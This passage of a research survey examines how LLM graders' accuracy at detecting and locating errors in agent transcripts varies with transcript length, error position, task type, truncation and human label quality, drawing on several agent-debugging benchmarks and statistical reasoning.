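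Even the long transcripts in *AgentProcessBench* are short. Only about 11% of all runs had 16 or more agent steps. In HotpotQA, only about 7% had eight or more, so the longest quarter includes runs of fewer than eight. The drop of 10 to 20 points in first-error accuracy therefore occurs at lengths a person could read in a few minutes. The benchmark can't show how much further accuracy would fall on a run of several hundred steps.

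### Naming the step that caused the failure

The longest runs with published localisation results come from Who&When, the benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents. In each of its 184 runs, annotators marked the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. That error is close to the root-cause step defined earlier. Because every run failed, the grader doesn't have to decide whether there is an error, and the benchmark can't provide a false-positive rate.

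Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, developed a method that breaks this task into parts:

1. An LLM works out which steps used the instructions or results of earlier ones.
2. If the transcript is long, the method divides it into segments. The LLM reads each segment in full, together with summaries of the others, and lists steps that may have contributed to the failure.
3. For each suspicious step, the LLM traces where its content came from and what later steps did with it.
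4. A final call compares the candidates and picks the step whose correction would most plausibly have saved the run.

With GLM-5.2 as the underlying model, DeFA identified the exact step in 52.7% of the runs. The best of seven other methods reached 43.5%, and a single prompt containing the whole transcript reached 17.9%. DeFA's results were similar with DeepSeek-V4-Pro (48.9%) and Qwen3.8-Max (50.0%).

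Accuracy generally fell as the runs got longer. With GLM-5.2, DeFA found the right step in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130, though it still beat every other method in that longest group. A figure of 17.2% requires at least 29 runs, 5 of them correct, and a group that small would give a rough 95% interval of 8% to 35%. The true accuracy on such runs is therefore uncertain, but very probably well below the overall 52.7%.

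Many of the answers that missed the exact step were close. DeFA's answer was within three steps of the marked step in 71.7% of all 184 runs. The single prompt came that close nearly as often, in 68.5% of runs, although its exact accuracy was only a third of DeFA's. But being within three steps means little on a short run, because a window of three steps either side covers at least half of an 8-step transcript, wherever it is centred.

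Deng and colleagues found that exact accuracy fell from 52.7% to 44.6% when the LLM processed each run as one piece instead of in segments. They report only the overall figures, so they don't show how much segmentation helped on the longest runs.

They also tested DeFA on 300 text transcripts from Who&When Pro, a newer collection whose developers deliberately inserted the errors. Exact accuracy with GLM-5.2 was much higher there, at 80.3% overall, but it was 67.6% on runs of 6 to 8 steps, compared with 49.3% for the best other method. An eight-step run is unlikely to strain the context window of a modern LLM, so accuracy can differ between length groups well before the window becomes a problem.

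### A result with no steady relation to length

*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a less regular pattern in the same Who&When runs. In its method, AgentLocate, an LLM first proposes a responsible agent and a step. Three LLM calls, each with a different prompt, then review the proposal and state their confidence, and a weighted vote combines their answers. The researchers train the first LLM on these reviews, and it then grades new transcripts alone.

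Who&When has two parts, which Xia and colleagues analysed separately. One contains 126 runs by automatically generated teams of agents, with an average of 8.6 steps. The other contains 58 runs by a hand-crafted team, with an average of 50. The researchers kept some runs from each part for testing and divided them into four groups by length in tokens. The grader was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. Converted from percentages to counts, its results were:

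| Generated teams: tokens | Right step | Hand-crafted team: tokens | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 4 of 11 | Under 3,000 | 3 of 6 |
| 2,000 to 2,500 | 3 of 10 | 3,000 to 5,200 | 1 of 6 |
| 2,500 to 2,900 | 4 of 10 | 5,200 to 12,000 | 0 of 6 |
| Over 2,900 | 5 of 11 | Over 12,000 | 0 of 6 |

In the runs by generated teams, accuracy shows no steady relation to length and was highest in the longest group. But these runs provide little evidence about the effect of length. The two middle groups together span only 900 tokens, and each group has only 10 or 11 runs, so one more correct answer raises a group's accuracy by 9 or 10 points.

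On the hand-crafted runs, all four correct answers were in the two shorter groups. This apparent decline could be due to chance, because if length made no difference, four correct answers among 24 runs would all fall in the same half about 9% of the time. The three other methods that name a step also never found the right one in runs above 12,000 tokens, but they all used the same small model, so their failures are not independent evidence.

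Naming the responsible agent was easier than finding the exact step. AgentLocate named the right agent in 13 of the 18 hand-crafted runs up to 12,000 tokens and in 2 of the 6 longer ones. A developer who only needs to know which agent to repair may therefore run into fewer grader errors than one who needs the exact step, at least until the transcripts become very long.

How the grader reads the transcript may also matter. AgentLocate found the right step in 9 of the 24 hand-crafted runs when it read them one step at a time, and in 4 when it read each run all at once. On the runs by generated teams, step-by-step reading was slightly worse (14 of 42 against 16). In Deng and colleagues' tests without AgentLocate, a plain step-by-step prompt also had higher exact accuracy than the single prompt (27.2% against 17.9% with GLM-5.2).

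The two studies are consistent. Deng and colleagues pooled both parts of Who&When, and their group of 33 to 130 steps must come largely from the hand-crafted part, where Xia and colleagues also found low accuracy on long runs. The only runs in which Xia and colleagues found no trend were all short. But the long runs in Who&When also come from a different team of agents from the short ones, so the benchmark alone can't show whether length causes the low accuracy. *TrajErrBench*, a set of agent runs with annotated errors, is relevant to that question, and *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that seven models' average accuracy in finding the critical error falls as runs get longer. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for root-cause localisation in long runs.

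### Very long transcripts and newer models

The length breakdowns above, for steps, first errors and root causes, don't separate missed errors from false alarms. That split exposed the failing cell in the example with 1,000 transcripts. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, 2026) reports that on very long coding transcripts, frontier models used as classifiers miss dangerous actions more often as length increases.

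A limited search found no breakdowns of grader accuracy by transcript length for models known to have been released since mid-2026. The most recent breakdown it found is Deng and colleagues' analysis with GLM-5.2. Older figures, especially those from Long-RewardBench, are a poor substitute for results on newer models. Unusable output probably accounts for much of the fall in accuracy on Long-RewardBench, and newer models may produce less of it. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) names a test of transcript length with live LLM graders as its next step. The researchers have preregistered the test, meaning they fixed the plan before collecting the data.

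## Is length itself the cause, or do task type and label quality explain the fall?

Long transcripts tend to come from different tasks than short ones. They also contain more errors and are harder for people to label, and some graders receive them with parts cut out. Any of these differences could lower measured accuracy even if a grader read long texts as well as short ones.

What a developer should do about the fall in accuracy depends on its cause. Splitting a transcript into pieces may help if the amount of text is the problem, but not if the human labels are wrong. If task type matters more than length, good results on long customer-service runs are no reason to trust a grader on long coding runs.

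### Two tasks of equal length

*TRAJDEBUG* tested seven LLMs on finding the critical error in failed runs from seven datasets. As in Who&When, the critical error is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Five of the datasets came from earlier benchmarks. The paper introduces the other two, which together form TrajErrBench and contain 400 customer-service runs from τ²-Bench and 86 software-engineering runs from SWE-Bench Pro.

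| Dataset | Task | Mean steps | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average of seven LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, generated teams | Web research | 8.7 | 46.8% | 39.8% |
| GAIA | Web research | 28.7 | 30.6% | 30.0% |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 29.3 | 52.5% | 45.7% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted team | Web research | 51.6 | 20.7% | 18.0% |
| WebShop | Online shopping | 51.8 | 32.0% | 22.3% |
| ALFWorld | Simulated household tasks | 60.0 | 19.0% | 13.1% |
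| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 119.7 | 17.4% | 14.0% |

Accuracy is generally lower on the datasets with longer runs, but there are large exceptions. GAIA and τ²-Bench runs are almost equally long, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro found the critical error in 30.6% of the GAIA runs and 52.5% of the τ²-Bench runs. All seven LLMs did better on τ²-Bench than on GAIA, by 9 to 22 percentage points. On average, they also did better on τ²-Bench than on the runs by generated teams, which are less than a third as long. They did about as badly on ALFWorld as on SWE-Bench Pro, whose runs are twice as long.

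The GAIA figure comes from only 49 runs. Gemini got 15 of them right, so the 95% interval is roughly 20% to 45%. Even the top of that range is below Gemini's score on τ²-Bench.

Part of the gap may come from the labels. Different teams labelled the two datasets, and the annotators of TrajErrBench saw suggestions from Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 before they decided. Gemini's suggestion matched the final label in 76.8% of the τ²-Bench runs. If the suggestions swayed the annotators, Gemini's later score as a grader is too high. But the four LLMs that made no suggestions also scored 9 to 21 points higher on τ²-Bench than on GAIA, so bias towards the three that did can't explain the whole gap.

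Even the direction of the length effect can depend on the task. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four recent LLM graders on six datasets of long written outputs and split each dataset into four equal groups by length. On DR-Bench, all four graders were more accurate around the second-shortest group than on the shortest or the longest. The researchers conclude that the relation between length and accuracy differs across datasets, and that accuracy doesn't simply fall as outputs get longer.

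But task type can't explain the whole fall. AgentProcessBench compared runs from the same source, and every grader still did worse on the longest quarter of them. Those long runs may have been harder in other ways, since an agent that struggles with a task often takes more steps.

### More errors to choose from

A long failed run usually contains many errors, and a grader that has to name the critical one must reject all the others. In a pilot study in *TRAJDEBUG*, three annotators examined every step of 50 failed runs, ten from each of five existing datasets. A step counted as wrong only if all three independently marked it. They found 381 errors in 1,373 steps, an average of 7.6 per run, and longer runs had more errors.

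Besides the one critical error in each run, there were 331 other errors across the runs. Agents later repaired 205 (62%). Another 104 persisted to the end of the run, and 22 stayed uncorrected but did not affect any later step. In one of the harmless cases, an agent counted four search results as two and never used the number.

A grader that noticed every error but couldn't tell which was critical would have to guess among an average of 7.6 candidates per run, and would be right about 13% of the time. If it could also rule out the repaired and harmless errors, (104 + 50) / 50 = 3.1 candidates would remain per run, and it would be right about a third of the time. So a grader could notice every error in a long transcript and still score badly on localisation.

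The method that the paper proposes, TrajDebug, is an attempt to narrow the choice:

1. An LLM rewrites each step at three levels of detail, so that later prompts can include nearby steps in full and distant ones in brief.
2. For each step, the LLM looks for conflicts with the task, with earlier events or within the step itself. It must quote both the wrong content and the evidence against it.
3. It groups repeated signs of the same mistake and checks whether the agent repaired it. It drops mistakes that had no lasting effect, but keeps a repaired one if the repair took more than half the run.
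4. A final call picks the critical error from the candidates that remain, though it may choose another step if the evidence is strong.

With Qwen3-235B as the underlying model, this raised average accuracy over the seven datasets from 25.7% to 34.1%, and accuracy on SWE-Bench Pro from 17.4% to 24.4%. The method used 40 times as many tokens as a single prompt. A majority vote over 40 single prompts, which used a similar number of tokens, had an average accuracy of 29.6%, so about half of the improvement came from the extra computation.

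In about 40% of the method's failures, the right step was on the final list but the LLM chose another. In a further 42%, the LLM never detected the error. Choosing between errors is therefore only part of the difficulty, because many critical errors are hard to detect.

This explanation applies mainly to localisation. Several errors in one run could make detection easier, because the grader has more chances to detect one. But a grader might also flag a sound run because of errors that the agent has repaired.

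### Missing text and missing information

Some graders do worse on long transcripts because they don't receive all the text. When the researchers prompted the seven LLMs directly, they cut every step to 2,048 characters and every run to 16,384 tokens. The run limit allows about 560 tokens per step for an average τ²-Bench run, but about 137 for an average SWE-Bench Pro run.

They tested whether the character limit on each step affected accuracy. Raising it to 8,192 characters reduced the share of truncated steps from 27.1% to 3.5%, but average accuracy went from 26.0% to 24.7%. More raw text therefore didn't help, though this test concerned the limit per step, not the limit on the whole run. Replacing TrajDebug's summaries with truncated text did reduce its accuracy, from 52.8% to 20.0% on τ²-Bench and from 24.4% to 15.1% on SWE-Bench Pro.

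When the three LLMs produced suggestions for the annotators, they received the full run, the correct task specification and details of how the run had failed, such as the failing tests. As graders, they received only a shortened run and the fact that it had failed. The table shows how often each LLM, in each role, named the step in the final human label.

| | τ²-Bench: as grader | τ²-Bench: with full details | SWE-Bench Pro: as grader | SWE-Bench Pro: with full details |
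|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.5% | 53.2% | 10.5% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 64.5% | 17.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.5% | 76.8% | 17.4% | 31.4% |

With full details, GPT-5.4 matched the human label slightly more often on the coding runs than on the customer-service runs, although the coding runs are four times as long. The other two LLMs still did worse on the coding runs. The figures for suggestions are probably too high, because the annotators saw the suggestions before they chose a label. But the score rose from 10.5% to 55.8% on the same runs, so the number of steps alone is unlikely to explain the low score. A grader that isn't shown which test failed may be unable to tell which of several doubtful edits caused the failure.

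Truncation also affects graders outside agent research. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that LLM graders of code were more accurate when the whole prompt fitted into their context window. Models with short windows often lost the most accuracy when it didn't fit, but even on prompts that fitted, they were mostly less accurate than the best grader. In *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (2025), the accuracy of automatic translation metrics was stable up to 256 tokens of source text and then fell rapidly. The researchers attribute the fall to a limit of 512 tokens for source and translation together, which most of the metrics share.

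A developer can check for truncation without human labels by comparing each transcript's length with the length of the text the grader received.

### Errors in the human labels

A grader's measured accuracy also depends on the accuracy of the human labels. Three annotators labelled each run in TrajErrBench, and the researchers report their agreement as Fleiss's kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. The formula is the same, but $p_o$ is the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over all items, and $p_e$ is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the whole pool match. Each run has dozens of possible steps, so random labels would rarely match, and kappa is close to the share of pairs that agree.

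For the critical step, kappa was 0.91 on τ²-Bench and 0.67 on SWE-Bench Pro. The second figure overstates agreement on the coding runs, because the annotators labelled 110 and the researchers kept only the 86 in which at least two of the three annotators chose the same step. The other 24 runs contain no agreeing pairs, so over all 110 the share of agreeing pairs would be about 52% instead of the reported 66.7%. Dropping the most ambiguous runs probably also made the coding dataset easier for graders.

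To see how label errors limit measured accuracy, suppose that the reference is right about a share $r$ of the transcripts and the grader about a share $a$, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If there are only two labels, such as "faulty" and "sound", they match when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A_{\text{measured}} = ra + (1-r)(1-a)$$

A perfect grader ($a = 1$) scores only $r$. Now suppose a grader is 95% accurate at every length, while the reference is 98% accurate on short transcripts and 88% accurate on long ones. The grader's measured accuracy is 0.931 + 0.001 = 93.2% on the short transcripts and 0.836 + 0.006 = 84.2% on the long ones. The developer would see a fall of 9 points caused entirely by the less accurate reference, even though the grader is equally accurate on both.

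When the task is to name a step, two wrong answers seldom coincide, so measured accuracy is roughly $ra$, where $r$ is the share of reference labels that are correct and $a$ is the grader's true accuracy. Label errors therefore lower an already low score by only a few points. Annotator agreement gives a rough estimate of $r$ for the coding runs. In each of the 86 runs that the researchers kept, either all three pairs of annotators agreed or just one did, so an average pairwise agreement of 66.7% means that the annotators were unanimous on about half of the runs. If the unanimous labels are correct and, pessimistically, half of the other labels are wrong, $r$ is 75%. The same assumptions give 93% for τ²-Bench.

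Gemini's true accuracy would be 52.5% / 0.93 = 56% on τ²-Bench and 17.4% / 0.75 = 23% on SWE-Bench Pro, which would narrow the gap between the two datasets from 35 points to 33. The gap would disappear only if the coding labels were right a third as often as the customer-service labels. Poor labels could therefore explain a modest fall in an accurate grader, such as the smallest falls on AgentProcessBench, but not most of the fall on TrajErrBench.

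The calculation assumes that the grader and the annotators make unrelated mistakes. If both overlook the same subtle error, they agree on a wrong label, and measured accuracy is too high. The LLM suggestions on TrajErrBench make shared mistakes more likely.

### Domain and kind of error

Agreement between raters can also vary when transcript length doesn't. *ToolFailBench* consists of 1,000 single-turn tasks in which a model has to decide whether to call a tool and then use the result, so the conversations are short and length plays no real part. Three automated raters labelled each response: a fixed set of rules and two LLM graders, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-4.7.

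Their agreement (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.51 on finance tasks, 0.64 on law, 0.67 on medicine, 0.71 on cybersecurity and 0.78 on real estate. It varied even more by kind of failure.

| Kind of failure | Raw agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The model skipped a tool it needed | 89% | 0.78 |
| It added invented data to the tool result | 84% | 0.60 |
| It ignored the tool result | 86% | 0.53 |
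| It called a tool without need | 95% | 0.23 |

The last row is the earlier example of a low kappa for a rare label. Most models in the benchmark almost never called a tool unnecessarily, so the raters would have agreed about 94% of the time by chance. The low kappa is therefore weak evidence that they disagreed about the cases in which a model did make an unnecessary call.

The differences between domains may partly reflect the kinds of failure in each. Finance had the most responses that ignored the tool result (a median of 12.2% by the fixed rules, compared with 0.7% in cybersecurity), and the raters agreed relatively poorly on that failure. A developer who compares long coding transcripts with short finance transcripts may therefore be comparing different mixtures of errors.

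All three raters were automatic, so their kappa measures consistency, not accuracy. The rules sometimes marked a correct answer as a failure because the model had paraphrased a value instead of copying it, and both LLMs overruled the rules in 8.4% of cases. But two LLM graders can also have the same weakness and agree on the wrong label.

### Longer inputs for graders, with the same content

The most direct test of length is to give a grader the same material in shorter and longer pieces. Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, did this for machine translation graders, using translations from English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese in which humans had already marked the errors with professional-style annotation.

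Three graders from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, each had to list the errors they found in the same translations, presented in three ways: as segments of one or a few sentences (103 tokens on average, including the source text), as whole documents (507 tokens) and as random groups of five documents (2,713 tokens). The task and the human marks stayed the same, so neither could explain a difference in the results.

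All three listed fewer errors when given longer pieces. Domhan and Zhu also measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs of translation systems that a grader put in the same order as the human annotations did. Ranking accuracy fell with length for Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o.

One possible reason is the length of the graders' answers. On the English-to-German texts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers averaged about 300 tokens per document when it judged the whole document at once, but totaled about 1,000 when it judged the segments separately. Domhan and Zhu point out that 99% of ordinary chat replies are shorter than 516 tokens, so models may rarely encounter answers long enough to list every error in a document.

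A second experiment separated the length of the text from the amount a grader had to judge at once. The graders again received the full text, but each prompt asked about only one sentence. This made the number of errors much more stable across lengths, particularly for GPT-4o, and improved the overlap with the human marks on long texts. Most of the loss therefore came from asking for too many judgements in one answer, not from the surrounding text. A little extra training on texts of different lengths also helped GPT-4o, but five worked examples of matching length hardly helped.

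The same approach might work for agent transcripts, with a grader that is given the whole run but judges one step per prompt. But this grader might miss a step that the agent should have taken, just as one that judges a translation sentence by sentence can't penalise a sentence that the translator left out.

For some graders, extra text makes little difference on average. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), LLM graders decided whether requests to a model were safe, with and without irrelevant information in the prompt. Most graders' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, hardly changed. These graders gave one verdict per request, which is a far narrower job than listing every error in a document.

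### Longer inputs for general question answering

Other experiments on length tested models on answering questions, not on grading transcripts. The results may carry over to graders, since graders are often the same LLMs.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, placed irrelevant text between the facts needed for a problem and the question about them. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than with short inputs. Failure to find the relevant text therefore does not explain the drop.

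Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, and even when the researchers masked the filler so the model couldn't attend to it. But the effect varied a great deal between the models tested, all of which are now old. On school mathematics problems with blank filler, GPT-4o lost 7 to 9 points, while a Gemini model gained 6 to 9.

Newer models show smaller effects on average. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of nonsense words in front of questions from four benchmarks. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mostly with reasoning switched off. Average accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points in 27 of the 32 model-benchmark pairs.

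Accuracy on individual questions was much less stable. For each question, the researchers sampled 20 answers without the extra words and 20 with them, and took the difference in accuracy. They summarized these differences with two measures, both corrected for random variation between samples. Instability is the average size of the difference, regardless of direction. Worst-tail degradation is the average loss in accuracy on the 10% of questions where accuracy fell most.

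GPT-5.4's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, fell by 2.1 points, but the worst tenth of questions lost 26.2 points on average. That tenth alone would lower overall accuracy by about 2.6 points, but small net gains on the other questions offset some of the loss. The largest loss in the worst tenth was 53.2 points, for Mistral Large 3 on a set of graduate-level science questions, where overall accuracy fell by only 3.0 points.

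This is hidden stratification with no obvious slice to check. The affected questions differed from model to model, and on MMLU-Pro the average correlation between two models' changes was zero. If graders behave the same way, a developer could add irrelevant text to every transcript, see almost no change in overall agreement, and miss that many individual verdicts had flipped. Zhang and colleagues found that a low level of reasoning sharply reduced the instability for GPT-5.4 but didn't remove it. Ten invented tokens were enough to cause some instability, so the effect isn't confined to long inputs.

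Irrelevant text is also easier to ignore than text on the same subject. *Context Rot* (2025), a report from Chroma, which develops retrieval technology, tested 18 models on finding one statement in a long document. The question and the statement stayed the same while the document grew. Accuracy fell with length, and it fell faster when the statement was less similar in meaning to the question.

The researchers then added distractors, sentences on the same topic that didn't answer the question. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop was larger in longer documents. Errors that an agent makes and later fixes resemble distractors, because each looks like the answer to "where did this go wrong?" A long failed run may therefore be harder to grade than an equally long run with irrelevant padding, and experiments that use only padding may underestimate the difficulty.

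### How much of the fall each explanation can carry

Gemini scores 35 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro than on τ²-Bench. Under the pessimistic assumptions above, label errors account for about 2 of those points. The lower chance of a lucky guess accounts for less than 3, since a step picked at random is right about once in 29 attempts on τ²-Bench and once in 120 on SWE-Bench Pro.

A change of task could account for much more. At equal length, Gemini's gap between GAIA and τ²-Bench is 22 points, more than 60% of the 35-point fall. For the average of the seven LLMs, the gap is about half of the fall. These figures estimate how much a change of task could contribute. Its actual contribution here is unknown because nobody has compared customer-service and coding runs of the same length in this way.

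The number of competing errors and the lack of information about the failure could each explain much of the rest of the fall. Their effects can't simply be added to that of task type, because coding runs are longer, contain more errors and are shortened more heavily. Both factors matter less when a grader only has to decide whether a run is faulty.

The evidence that length itself lowers accuracy is strongest for graders that must find many errors in one pass. The translation experiments suggest that asking for one judgement at a time removes most of this effect. When a recent model gives a single answer, 10,000 extra tokens usually change its average accuracy by a few points at most. Neither result covers agent transcripts of several hundred thousand tokens, where the effect could be much larger.

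## Are errors late in a transcript harder to catch?

Studies that break results down by error position don't agree that late errors are harder to catch. In failed coding runs, one method did worst on the earliest errors. In other long agent runs, whether early or late errors are harder depends on the task. Most of this evidence is about locating errors within a transcript. It is plausible that graders fail to notice that a long transcript contains an error when the only one comes near the end, but this is still mostly an assumption.

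### Four meanings of "late"

An error can be late by the three measures introduced earlier: the number of steps before it, the number of steps after it and its relative position (its step number divided by the length of the run). It can also be late because it is far from the evidence that exposes it, such as an instruction, a tool result or a failed test.

Suppose a user asks at step 1 for a sales report with all amounts in euros, and an agent takes 100 steps to compile it. The table compares three errors the agent could make.

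| Error | Steps before | Steps after | Relative position | Distance from evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 20: miscopies a figure from a file it opened at step 19 | 19 | 80 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Step 90: misquotes a total it calculated at step 89 | 89 | 10 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Step 90: gives the totals in dollars | 89 | 10 | 0.90 | 89 |

The two errors at step 90 are equally late by the first three measures. But a grader can catch the misquoted total by comparing two neighbouring steps, while it can catch the wrong currency only if it still takes the request at step 1 into account.

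The number of steps before an error and the number after it could affect a grader in different ways. Earlier steps give the grader more correct text to flag by mistake, while later steps add consequences that may make the error easier or harder to notice. The two numbers add up to the transcript's length minus one, so an error with 200 steps before it can occur only in a transcript of at least 201 steps. A study that groups errors by step number alone may therefore measure the effect of length.

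### Position in short chains of reasoning

Some of the evidence on error position comes from process reward models, which score each step of a solution, and from LLMs prompted to do the same. *MPBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on questions about science, mathematics and common sense, many with images. GPT-4o had inserted errors into correct solutions, most often at step 4. The analysis by position covers errors at steps 2 to 10.

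In the step correctness task, the grader received a whole solution along with the right answer and scored every step. In the reasoning process search task, it received only the steps so far and had to choose between a correct and an incorrect next step. Performance on the search task generally fell as the error came later. Performance on the step correctness task depended less on position, and some models improved at later steps.

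Xu and colleagues suggest that the search task gets harder because errors accumulate or the number of possible paths grows. For step correctness, they suggest that extra context makes models more confident, or that training data favours later steps. A grader in the search task also never sees what follows the error, so the result reflects only the effect of the steps before it. A developer who grades finished transcripts is closer to the step-correctness task, where lateness did little harm. But the models date from early 2025 or before, and step 10 is still early in most agent runs.

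*SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared where graders placed errors with where the errors actually were. The 2,995 flawed mathematics solutions averaged 8.7 steps, and the first error came at step 4.7 on average. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model, and o3-mini, an LLM, tended to place errors too late, whereas MathShepherd, another process reward model, tended to place them too early.

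The Qwen model judged 90.8% of the correct steps accurately but only 42.9% of the wrong ones. Its overall accuracy was 74.5% because about two thirds of the steps were correct. Skywork-PRM-7B had the opposite problem, and its accuracy was 22.7% on correct steps and 93.0% on wrong ones. The four LLMs were more balanced, but all were more accurate on correct steps than on wrong ones.

Such rates can produce a position effect even if the grader is equally good at every step. Suppose a grader flags each wrong step with probability $s$ and each correct step with probability $f$, independently, and its first flag counts as its answer. To locate a first error at step $k$, it must pass the $k-1$ correct steps before it and then flag the right one:

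$$P(\text{exact}) = s(1-f)^{k-1}$$

With the Qwen model's rates ($s$ = 0.429, $f$ = 0.092), this gives a 39% chance of correctly locating a first error at step 2, 20% at step 9 and 0.4% at step 50. Even with a false-alarm rate of only 1%, the chance would fall from 42% at step 2 to 26% at step 50. So late first errors should be harder to locate for a grader that labels steps one by one, because it has more chances to raise a false alarm before reaching them. This may partly explain why first-error accuracy in *AgentProcessBench* fell more than step accuracy on long runs.

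### Late errors are often different errors

Li and colleagues also sorted the errors by the kind of reasoning they occurred in. The table shows the average of the published scores across the subtypes of each kind. Each score combines F1 on correct steps and F1 on wrong steps, and random guessing scores 50.

| Kind of reasoning | Average first wrong step | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
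| Restating the problem | 1.5 | 60 | 65 |
| Breaking it into parts | 3.0 | 57 | 65 |
| Gathering relevant facts | 3.1 | 59 | 67 |
| Deducing a conclusion | 5.4 | 71 | 79 |
| Checking earlier steps | 6.9 | 66 | 75 |
| Combining conclusions | 7.2 | 79 | 81 |

Both graders did better on the three kinds of error that come later, which is the opposite of what one would expect if lateness itself made errors hard to catch. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of position, because some kinds of error may be easier to spot wherever they occur. A false final summary may contradict conclusions stated just above it, whereas a poor plan can look reasonable until it fails.

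In ordinary transcripts, the kind of reasoning also varies with position. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 reasoning chains with human labels. The chains average 4,418 tokens and 16 sections. The early sections mostly analyse the problem, reflection and checking become more common in the middle, and conclusions increase towards the end. The best grader reported, GPT-4-turbo, had an F1 score of only 40.8% for finding the sections with errors. That score covers errors at all positions, so it is evidence that long reasoning is hard to check, but it doesn't show whether late errors are harder to catch than early ones.

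An older benchmark, ProcessBench (2024), established the task of finding the first error in a mathematics solution. By Li and colleagues' count, it has 3,400 solutions averaging 7.1 steps, so even an error in the last step of a typical solution would have only about six steps before it.

Researchers can separate the effect of an error's position from the effect of its kind by choosing the two independently. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates pairs of conversations about the same documents and places a single flaw in one turn of one conversation, sampling both the kind of flaw and the turn. The grader gets credit only if it names the better conversation, the flawed turn and the kind of flaw. An automatic check discards pairs in which the flaw ended up in a different turn from the one chosen.

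Even this design can't make an error's position fully independent of its kind. Two of its seven kinds of flaw, contradicting an earlier claim and forgetting an earlier instruction, can't occur in the first turn. The later such errors occur, the further back their evidence lies. The method would suit tests of position well, but the flaws are synthetic and the conversations lack the tool calls and failed attempts of an agent run.

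### Exact-step accuracy falls with length at constant skill

The chance of guessing the right one of $T$ steps is $1/T$, or 11% for 9 steps and 0.8% for 120. If a grader really identifies the error in a share $s$ of runs and guesses in the rest, its accuracy is

$$a = s + \frac{1-s}{T}$$

With $s$ fixed at 20%, accuracy is 29% at 9 steps and 21% at 120. The loss of lucky guesses alone costs 8 points.

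Accuracy falls much more if skill means narrowing down the search. Suppose a grader can always tell which third of the transcript contains the error, but has to guess within that third. It is right 33% of the time in the 9-step run, where it chooses among 3 steps, and 2.5% of the time in the 120-step run, where it chooses among 40. Both results are three times as good as chance, so accuracy can fall from 33% to 2.5% with no loss of skill in this sense.

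Giving credit for near misses doesn't solve the problem. If an answer within five steps of the error counts as correct, and the error is equally likely to be at any step, a random guess succeeds about 85% of the time in a 9-step transcript and about 9% of the time in a 120-step one.

Accuracy by position has a similar weakness, because a grader may favour certain positions. A grader that always named step 4 would locate every error at step 4 and none elsewhere. The different tendencies of the Qwen model and MathShepherd suggest that real graders have milder biases of this kind. A high score on late errors is therefore informative only if we also know how often the grader names a late step when the error is early.

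### Early errors followed by a lot of activity

*TrajAudit* (2026) found that errors near the start of long coding runs were harder for its method to catch than later ones. The method uses an LLM agent to investigate a failed run. It hides the tool results of most steps, and the agent chooses which to open. The researchers tested it on 102 failed runs in which annotators had marked the earliest decisive error.

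The method found 19% to 26% of errors in the first 20% of steps, depending on the underlying LLM, and 54% to 57% of errors between 35% and 65% of the way through. The researchers' explanation is that a middle error has correct steps before it and wrong steps after it, while every step after a very early error builds on that error. For example, an agent may adopt a bad plan at the start and write the first visibly wrong code much later. The comparison does not show whether accuracy falls again near the end of a run.

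Among the method's wrong answers, 81% were later than the true step, by an average of 14.5 steps. Some of this may be due to where the errors occur. When an error lies a fifth of the way through a run, about 80% of the other steps come after it, so even random wrong answers would mostly be too late. The researchers' reading of the failed cases is better evidence for their explanation than the 81% figure.

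Graders may also place errors late because they work backwards from the outcome. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), LLM monitors checked 107 faulty solutions with and without access to the answer.

| Where the monitor placed the error | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| On the right step | 26.1% | 37.9% |
| Too late | 20.9% | 34.7% |
| Nowhere (missed, or no step named) | 38.3% | 16.5% |

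Knowing the answer helped the monitors detect faulty solutions much more than it helped them locate the error once they had noticed one. When they named a step, the share that were right rose only from 42% to 45%, while the share that were too late rose from 34% to 42%. This pattern is consistent with the monitors working backwards from the outcome, though the study didn't establish that they did. If they did, early errors would be the hardest to locate, because more text separates them from the outcome.

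*LongRCA Bench* has much longer runs, averaging 156 steps. It contains 1,140 failed runs from five sources covering software repair, terminal tasks, travel planning, everyday services and web browsing. Human annotators marked the root-cause step in each run. Half of the runs continue for at least 48 steps after that step, and 28.4% continue for more than 100.

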